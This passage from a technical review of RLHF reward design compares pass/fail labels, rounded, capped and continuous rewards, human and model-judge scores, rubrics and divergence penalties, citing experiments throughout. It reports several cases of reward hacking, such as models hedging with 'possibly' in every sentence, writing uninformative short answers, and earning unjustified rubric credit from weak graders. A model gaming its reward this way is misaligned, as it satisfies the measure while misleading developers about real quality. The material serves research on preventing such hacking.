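In practice nobody knows the right thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from how uncertain the reward model is. Their method, reward clustering, needs no retraining:

1. Score each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of the reward model's internal units switched off. The spread of the four scores estimates the uncertainty.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their true rewards lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other.
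3. Group the answers so that every pair in a group has a probability above a cut-off $p^*$.
4. Replace the rewards with whole numbers in order of the groups' average rewards.

For Skywork V1, $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 2. If two answers' mean rewards differ by 6, there is a 92% chance that their rewards lie within 10 of each other. This is above $p^*$, so the answers can share a group. If the means differ by 9, the chance falls to 64% and the answers go in separate groups.

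The last step discards the size of the gaps between groups. If a clumsy answer falls one group below a good one, and a dangerous answer falls one group below the clumsy one, the reward drops by one point each time. Reward clustering therefore reintroduces the problem that Whitfill and Slocum identified in win/loss labels, although only between groups.

It also can't correct large errors. If the four scores for each Wimbledon answer hardly varied, these settings would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group, and Cabal and Farah, who are also correct, in another with the two wrong answers.

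Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where prompts have several acceptable answers. They counted two rewards as equal if the difference was less than 10% of the spread for that prompt. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw reward | Split at the median | Reward clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
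| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clustering raised specificity for all four reward models. It lowered discriminative ability slightly for the Skywork models and more for the other two. Splitting the answers into two levels at the median did much worse. It always puts half the answers in each group, however many are good, and it cut Skywork V1's discriminative ability from 99.2% to 67.6%. These results support fitting the number of reward levels to the prompt, but not using pass/fail rewards in general.

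The size of the benefit is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 98.2% and 43.6% for Skywork V1 with clustering at the default number of repeated scores. By those figures, specificity rose by about one point instead of ten, and the average of the two measures hardly changed. Clustering also lowered accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM. That measure requires every acceptable answer to outscore every unacceptable one, so ties count as failures, which explains part of the drop.

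### Training against rounded rewards

The more important test is to train a language model against the rounded reward. Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw by training them on two kinds of win/loss pairs. In most pairs, the winner followed a checkable instruction and the loser did not. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, and the winner had hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These spurious pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another.

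With 20% spurious pairs, training on the raw reward first improved instruction-following and then damaged it, while hedging became increasingly common. By step 112, the model put "possibly" into nearly every sentence of its answer to a riddle. The model trained on clustered rewards hedged only slightly on the same riddle, and its answer did not change between steps 64 and 112. Its instruction-following also held up. With 10% spurious pairs, the raw reward still did some harm, but hedging did not come to dominate the answers. Clipping extreme rewards worked well with 10% spurious pairs but failed badly with 20%.

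This is unusually clear evidence about over-optimisation. A program checks whether the model followed the instruction, so true quality is visible throughout training. Both runs use the same reward model and differ only in how fine the reward is. However, the set-up favours the method, because the researchers made the spurious preference much weaker than the real one, as their theory requires.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts against each of the four reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty. Tests on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustered rewards did significantly better in 10 and significantly worse in none. The table shows the scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2 before this training.

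| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

"Significantly" here means by more than one standard deviation over three runs, which is a loose standard. The worst result was with Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, where clustering lowered the average by 18 points because in one run the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the drop does not count as significant. The same failure occurred with raw rewards, so clustering may not have caused it.

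Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where training on the raw reward more than halved the MATH score. It prevented most of that drop, but the model still ended up worse than before training. With the Skywork models, whose raw rewards did no harm, clustering added little or nothing. These results suggest that clustering mainly protects against a poor reward model.

### Pass/fail rewards for facts and conversation

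In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer factual errors, using a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. They compared this binary reward with VeriScore, which rewards the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, one of them false. VeriScore gives it 0.95. Padding the answer with 20 obvious truths raises the score to 0.975, although the error remains. The binary reward is 0 in both cases, and only removing the error raises it.

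The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of open-ended requests on which a language model judges the answers.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The model trained on VeriScore made fewer errors, partly by writing vague, high-level statements, and its general quality fell. The binary reward reduced errors further, with almost no loss of general quality.

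These rewards differ in more than fineness. VeriScore checks each claim for support, while the binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen and colleagues tried two variants that help to separate the causes. When the checking model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a pass or fail, training exploited that model's bias towards certain styles, which favours the coarse reward. But training on a binary version of VeriScore, with a threshold at 0.5, still lowered general quality, which suggests that making a flawed measure coarser can leave the flaw in place.

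The model could exploit the binary reward too. With a weaker KL penalty, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which avoided errors because they made so few claims.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison while training a model for empathetic conversation. Their reward model estimated the probability that an answer was better than a fixed reference answer. They used this probability directly as a continuous reward, or rounded it to a win or a loss to get a binary one. The binary reward delayed reward hacking, which with this reward model meant ever longer answers. They show the delay in training curves but don't state its size.

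A binary reward failed elsewhere in the same project. A second judge classified whether a reply sounded human-written, and the reward was 1 if it did. The version given only the reply, without the conversation, was right about 91% of the time on test data. Training against it still led to severe reward hacking, with replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. A pass/fail reward gives nothing extra for pushing an answer far beyond the pass mark, but it still rewards any trick that gets an answer over it.

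### A continuous reward with a ceiling

Rounding does two things at once. It removes small differences, and it limits how much any single answer can earn. Developers can have the limit without the rounding. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the reward through the logistic function:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new reward is the probability that the answer beats the reference. Raising the gap $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ from 0 to 2 increases this probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the language model gets little extra reward for extreme scores.

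Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared several ways of transforming the reward. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, judged by another language model.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
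| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Logistic function | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The researchers chose the best checkpoints on other prompts, so a final score can be slightly higher.)

Quality collapsed completely with the unchanged reward but stayed near its peak with the logistic function. All four methods reached almost the same peak, so the logistic function's ceiling on the reward gave developers more time to stop training but did not produce a better model. The logistic function also held up over a second pass through the data, unlike rescaling. Fu and colleagues still expect hacking if training goes on long enough.

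Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running average of the rewards and so rose with them. The choice of algorithm also matters. With GRPO, which compares answers within a group, even the unchanged reward did not lead to hacking in these experiments, and the logistic function helped only slightly.

There is also a theoretical reason to limit rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may give no protection if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not extremely rare. The model can then raise its average reward without limit by occasionally giving vastly overrated answers, while barely moving from the reference model.

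For example, suppose one answer in a million from the reference model is a particular answer that the reward overrates by 1,000 points. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Now suppose another answer is overrated by a million points and appears once in a trillion times. Giving it once in 100,000 times also raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Neither change improves true quality. If no answer could earn more than 1, the same changes would raise the average reward by at most 0.01 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second.

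Capping each answer's reward is enough to prevent this failure, so the failure gives no reason to prefer discrete rewards to bounded continuous ones. The failure may also be rare at present. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for word sequences that one of the models overrated, the best one they found scored only about 2 points above normal. The language model was so unlikely to write that sequence that using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, so light tails don't rule out the ordinary rise and fall in quality.

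### When a coarse reward teaches nothing

The case for finer rewards is easiest to see in a group of eight answers to one prompt. All eight may fail on a hard problem, though some come closer than others. If the problem is easy, all eight may be equally good, but a continuous reward will still give them slightly different scores. The table shows the weights from a continuous score and from pass/fail, calculated as in the Wimbledon example.

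| Problem | Scores | Best answer's weight | Worst answer's weight | Weights from pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: no answer passes | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | +1.95 | −1.05 | all 0 |
| Easy: all equally good | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94, 0.96 | +1.95 | −1.05 | all 0 |

Pass/fail gives the model nothing to learn from on either problem. That is a loss on the hard problem, where the score shows which attempts were more promising, but it is correct on the easy problem, where the score trains the model on noise. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, this noise gets the same weight as the real differences on the hard problem. Without that division, the weights on the easy problem would be a tenth of those on the hard one.

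Wasted groups are common when a task is difficult. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If it succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are all passes or all failures. Partial credit is therefore most useful early in training or on hard problems.

Near-ties can be a problem too. Razin and colleagues, whose compressed reward taught slowly despite ordering answers perfectly, measure the problem by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled from the language model. For standard RLHF, they prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least of order

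$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Shrinking every reward gap tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold and raises this lower bound by a factor of 4.6. The variance depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the same reward model may train one language model quickly and another slowly.

They also prove that a reward model can be the faster of two even if it orders almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model could reach the accuracy in their theorem by ranking a single answer correctly against all the others and reversing every other pair. If that answer is good and the language model is likely enough to produce it, a large reward for it can improve the language model quickly, at least at first.

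Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Reward differences between better and worse answers help training, but those between equally good answers harm it. Both kinds make the reward rise faster, so a developer can't tell from reward variance alone whether a finer reward will help or harm the model. They concede that rounding may slow learning and so lower the best quality a model reaches.

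A finer reward can also be harder to exploit if the extra detail comes from checking something new. When Zhang and colleagues trained their empathy judge, they multiplied a pass/fail reward for its verdict by a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of its reasoning, so a wrong verdict earned zero however good the reasoning looked. Accuracy on held-out data kept improving with this combined reward, whereas with the pass/fail reward alone, the training reward quickly levelled off and held-out accuracy then declined.

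Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends a similar design based on experience with small training runs. Verma advises adding partial credit when the reward stays at zero, and making the reward depend on a correct result if the model starts to exploit the partial credit.

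## Where do quality scores come from, and can they be gamed too?

A quality score can hold more information than a win/loss label, because it shows how much better one answer is than another as well as which is better. The extra detail helps only if it reflects quality and not the judge's errors. Developers get scores from four main sources: people who rate answers on a fixed scale, language models that do the same, weighted lists of criteria, and reward models. Many reward models were trained only on win/loss labels, so nobody judged the size of the differences between their scores.

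Anyone can turn two scores into a win/loss label by checking which is higher, so scores may seem at least as useful as labels. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to enter a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

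| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

(The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.)

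Comparing items was more accurate and faster than scoring them in every task. People evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting, so asking for scores can lose information that a comparison would capture. However, the difference was only two points for judging taglines, the task closest to judging written answers.

Shah and colleagues also prove that the squared error of both methods shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of judgments. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, which they recommend measuring on a few items with known answers. Comparisons lose their advantage when items are very far apart, because if one item wins almost every time, it is hard to estimate the distance between them.

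### Agreement between human judges

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate answers on a five-level scale. The same people gave the graded preferences that Wang and colleagues used to train reward models. Both papers report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises larger disagreements more.

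| Judgment | Agreement before filtering | Agreement after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Strength of preference | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Before filtering, people agreed only moderately, and about equally, in both formats. Much of the later agreement came from discarding data. The researchers excluded about half of the ratings and dropped 22% of the preference pairs only because they had no clear overall winner. Filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the answers that people find hardest to judge, which a language model will still write during training.

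Agreement varies widely across other datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.27 for graded preferences in the MultiPref dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports more than 0.8 in every part of its data, again after strict filtering. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.97.

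The fairest test has the same people both rate and compare the same items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. It produced one ranking from each expert's ratings and another from their comparisons, then measured how well the experts' rankings matched, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found something similar for text, which is closer to model answers than paintings are. When people marked errors in the output of the two best translation systems, they agreed more if they saw both translations side by side.

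Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers, and the two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and only 14% of all pairs had opposite winners. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting some ties as half a match.

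The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. An evaluation based on wins may therefore favour a model trained on wins.

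There is less evidence on whether a person's standards drift over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were and later repeated some of the ratings. Depending on the aspect of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and the average change was at most a third of a point on a five-point scale. This suggests good short-term consistency, but 24 repeats are too few to detect a slow drift.

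### What the numbers on a scale mean

People also use the same scale differently, so an average of several people's ratings mixes these differences with differences in quality, as Zhao and colleagues note in the painting study. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) treats this as a general problem, in which each reviewer may distort the scale in an unknown way.

Using the gap between two scores removes some of these differences. If a strict person rates two answers 2 and 3 and a generous person rates them 4 and 5, the gap is 1 in both cases. But this works only if the same person rates both answers, and it doesn't help if some people use more of the scale than others. Someone who uses only 3 and 4 will give scores with smaller gaps than someone who uses everything from 1 to 5.

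As Whitfill and Slocum pointed out, a rating of 5 doesn't necessarily mean five times as much quality as a rating of 1. HelpSteer2 codes its five levels from 0 to 4, so the same judgments give a ratio of 4 to 0 instead of 5 to 1. The steps between levels may also be unequal. Moving from 1 to 2 might mean removing dangerous advice, while moving from 4 to 5 might mean improving the wording. A loss that matches score gaps would treat these improvements as equal. Willingness to pay avoids this problem in principle, although people's stated amounts are noisy.

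Ratings provide a level that means the same thing for every item, which comparisons alone can't do. In the painting study, two methods of converting comparisons into scores differed by 0.28 points on average. Tying both to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on reduced the difference to 0.16. The researchers therefore used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to set the scale.

### Should a model judge score answers or compare them?

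The best evidence for scores comes from language models used as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway a judge when it compares two answers and when it scores them separately. They recorded which answer a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, flattering or elaborate without changing its content. The rewritten loser won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the answers, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each one from 1 to 7. All four judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar difference.

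A second test used prompts with three formatting instructions, so that a program could check which answers followed them. When both answers followed all three, the judges scored them equally in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Direct comparison therefore creates winners among equally good answers, much as continuous rewards do in reinforcement learning. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded assertive, the larger judges became much less accurate at comparing the answers, while their accuracy at scoring hardly changed.

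These results are direct evidence against the view that win/loss labels are safer than quality scores. A side-by-side comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two answers, even if the difference is irrelevant. However, the tests covered only three irrelevant features, and the judges did not write out their reasoning before judging.

The scores may also be robust partly because the scale is coarse. With seven levels, a small bias will seldom move an answer to the next level, and the frequent ties show that the scores rarely separated similar answers. Tripathi and colleagues therefore give a strong reason to have model judges assess answers one at a time, but a weaker reason to use a finer scale.

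Other studies favour comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which model judges' comparisons tended to be more stable than their scores and closer to human judgment. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its estimates correlated with actual difficulty at 0.40 when it compared questions and at 0.18 when it scored them. These studies mostly measure accuracy on ordinary items, while Tripathi and colleagues measured resistance to a planted distraction. The same format could make a judge both more accurate and easier to fool.

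Model judges also tend to cluster their scores. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6 out of 7, whereas people often gave a 7. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that models mostly rated academic papers 6 or 7. If nearly all scores are 6 or 7, nearly all score gaps are 0 or 1, and the scale conveys little more than a win/loss label with ties. Such scores may still put items in the right order. When that study checked its ratings against human scores, the advantage of comparing papers rather than scoring them individually came from where the ratings fell on the scale, not from how they ordered the papers.

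*TrustJudge* (2025) proposes finer scales, with up to 100 points, and scores that average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that puts 60% probability on a 6 and 40% on a 7 would give 6.4. The method aims to reduce cases where the judge's scores favour one answer but its direct comparison favours the other. The extra digits reflect how the judge divides its probability between ratings, so they improve the training signal only if this division reflects the quality of the answer. Repeated scores can also vary, as they did for the judge in continuous-utility DPO.

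### How a length bonus enters wins and score gaps

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and adds 0.1 to the longer of two answers, whatever its quality. Each gap in the table is the short answer's score minus the long answer's.

| True quality (short, long) | Judge's scores | Recorded winner | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 | short, correctly | 0.30 | 0.20 |
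| 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.65 | long, wrongly | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.70 | long, but equally good | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.90 | long, correctly | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The bonus reverses the winner only when the short answer is better by less than 0.1. If true gaps are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, this happens in 10% of pairs. But the bonus makes the score gap wrong by 0.1 in every pair. In the first row, a loss that matches score gaps with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the short answer's odds by 7.4 instead of 20, so training would still favour the better answer, but less strongly than it should.

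Scores pass on a small bias more often than win/loss labels, but the labels can exaggerate it in close pairs, so which format does more harm depends on the pairs. If every true gap were larger than 0.1, the length bonus would never change a win/loss label, but scores would still teach the model that length is worth 0.1. If two answers are equally good, a win/loss label gives the longer one a full win, for which DPO has no finite target. Matching the recorded gap of 0.1 would multiply the longer answer's odds by only 2.7.

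Averaging more scores from the same judge reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that every score shares. Such a bias does more harm if the bonus it adds has no upper limit. For example, if a judge adds 0.1 for every extra 100 words, reinforcement learning keeps rewarding the model for longer answers.

The correlation between quality scores and length varies by source. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites evidence that reward-model scores correlate strongly with length. In the human ratings of HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and length was only 0.08. This correlation is an imperfect measure of bias, because longer answers may be more helpful, but such a low value suggests that careful human raters need not favour length much.

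### Do rubrics reduce gaming?

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of criteria. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 0.8. Every judgment is pass or fail, but the total can take many values.

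In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rubric rewards from either a weak or a strong grader. They checked the results with three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they measured how much of the credit the model had newly earned on rubric criteria was rejected by all three checkers.

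A better grader reduced gaming considerably. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The weak grader often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for example, or for a claim the answer only implied. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

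Even a good grader can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the medical model trained with a strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kind of judges assessed overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for accuracy. They also became much longer, so the usual bias towards longer answers can't explain why judges without the rubric preferred the original.

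About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. An answer that met all of these but failed every check for errors or unwanted material would still score at least 0.90. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance explains the decline, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, and they ran each setting only once.

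In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge that applied rubrics, and the trained models learned to exploit them. Both studies show that models can game rubrics, but neither trained a comparison model on a single overall score from the same grader, so they don't show whether rubrics are easier or harder to game than overall scores.

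### Scores from reward models

Many experiments on continuous scores, including Whitfill and Slocum's simulation and Fisch and colleagues' distillation, take the scores from a reward model. If that reward model was trained on win/loss labels using the Bradley–Terry model, its scores have no common baseline across prompts, so a reward of 12 on one prompt and 5 on another doesn't show which answer is better. Using the gap between two answers' scores on the same prompt avoids this problem, but the gap still reflects any errors the reward model makes about those answers.

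*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors with RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs that each match a sound answer with a gamed one. The pairs cover 13 gaming patterns, including false claims of authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers prepared the sound answers, a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, and law students checked the results. The two versions were almost equal in length, so length bias can't explain the failures on these pairs.

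The table shows how often eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher on the 967 pairs reserved for testing. Ties count as failures.

| Reward model | Parameters | All patterns | Weakest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% |
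| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% |

The models failed to prefer the sound answer in 16% to 32% of pairs. The largest model did worse than one with 3 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent these errors. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between patterns. GRM's worst result, 21.4%, was on answers that had lost their appropriate caveats, but it was right every time on one kind of broken reasoning. Training against GRM could therefore reward overconfidence even if its average accuracy seemed acceptable.

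These rates don't predict how often gaming will occur in training, because the researchers chose the flaws instead of letting a language model discover them. A trained model might never produce some of these patterns, or might find others that the benchmark lacks.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched ten reward models for hidden biases without choosing the answers in advance. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models build text from, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 to 256,000 of them.

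The results differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer. One ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, while another put "freedom" first. Both scored some words for minority groups near the bottom, alongside terms for violence or fragments of computer code. The researchers suggest that these words often appear in rejected answers in safety data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves. Several models also gave higher scores to common words, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

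Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models with a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked about 7,500 people, objects and ideas by voting on pairs. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs, which shows that a precise score can depend heavily on the choice of reward model. The low correlation with the human ranking doesn't measure performance on normal requests, because the website's users may not be representative and one-word answers are unlike most training data.

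Some of these differences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about connection with others. Training on more preference data reduced the difference in the researchers' own runs, but a clear gap remained in another family of reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences.

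## How does changing the label compare with other defences?

Developers can also try to reduce over-optimisation without changing the labels. They can penalise the model more heavily for moving away from the reference model, give less weight to rewards based on little data, add penalties as new exploits appear, or collect judgments on the model's latest answers. If these methods work well with win/loss labels, over-optimisation is a weaker reason to collect quality scores.

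### Why thin coverage limits every label format

A preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write, and training moves the model towards answers that nobody has judged. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example that has one prompt and four possible answers. In the version described here, the reward model can learn only the true reward or one particular false reward.

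| Answer | Share under the reference model | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 |

If the data consist of ten comparisons between answers drawn from the reference model, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears. In that case, the two rewards fit the data equally well, and the reward model may learn the false one. Exact scores would not help, because a judge would give the usual answer 0.5 and the poor answer 0 whichever reward was true.

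Real reward models generalise from similar answers, so continuous scores could indirectly help them rate unfamiliar ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of graded labels, finer labels improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. But a more precise score for a 200-word answer gives little information about a 900-word answer if the data contain nothing like the longer one.

### A stronger divergence penalty

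As Kwa and colleagues showed, a KL penalty can be weak against rare answers. Raising an answer's share from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2,$$

which is about 50 for the same change. They prove that this quantity limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on the trained model's answers than on the reference model's.

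Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) changes one line of DPO. It replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log\rho$ with $\beta(\rho + \log\rho)$, where $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with at most 11 times for χPO.

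In the four-answer example, when training uses the false reward with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum gives the rare, bad answer 94% of the time, and average true quality falls from 0.30 to 0.03. χPO's optimum gives the bad answer 26% of the time, and average true quality rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.36, because the usual answer also becomes more common.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using ordinary win/loss labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the final model's summaries to baseline summaries.

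| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

This is better evidence about over-optimisation than most experiments on score gaps provide, because it follows quality well past the peak. DPO and χPO were almost equal after one pass with the usual $\beta$. Further training did much less damage with χPO, though quality still declined. The same $\beta$ keeps a model closer to the reference model under χPO than under DPO, so some of the benefit may come from this tighter constraint.

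### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

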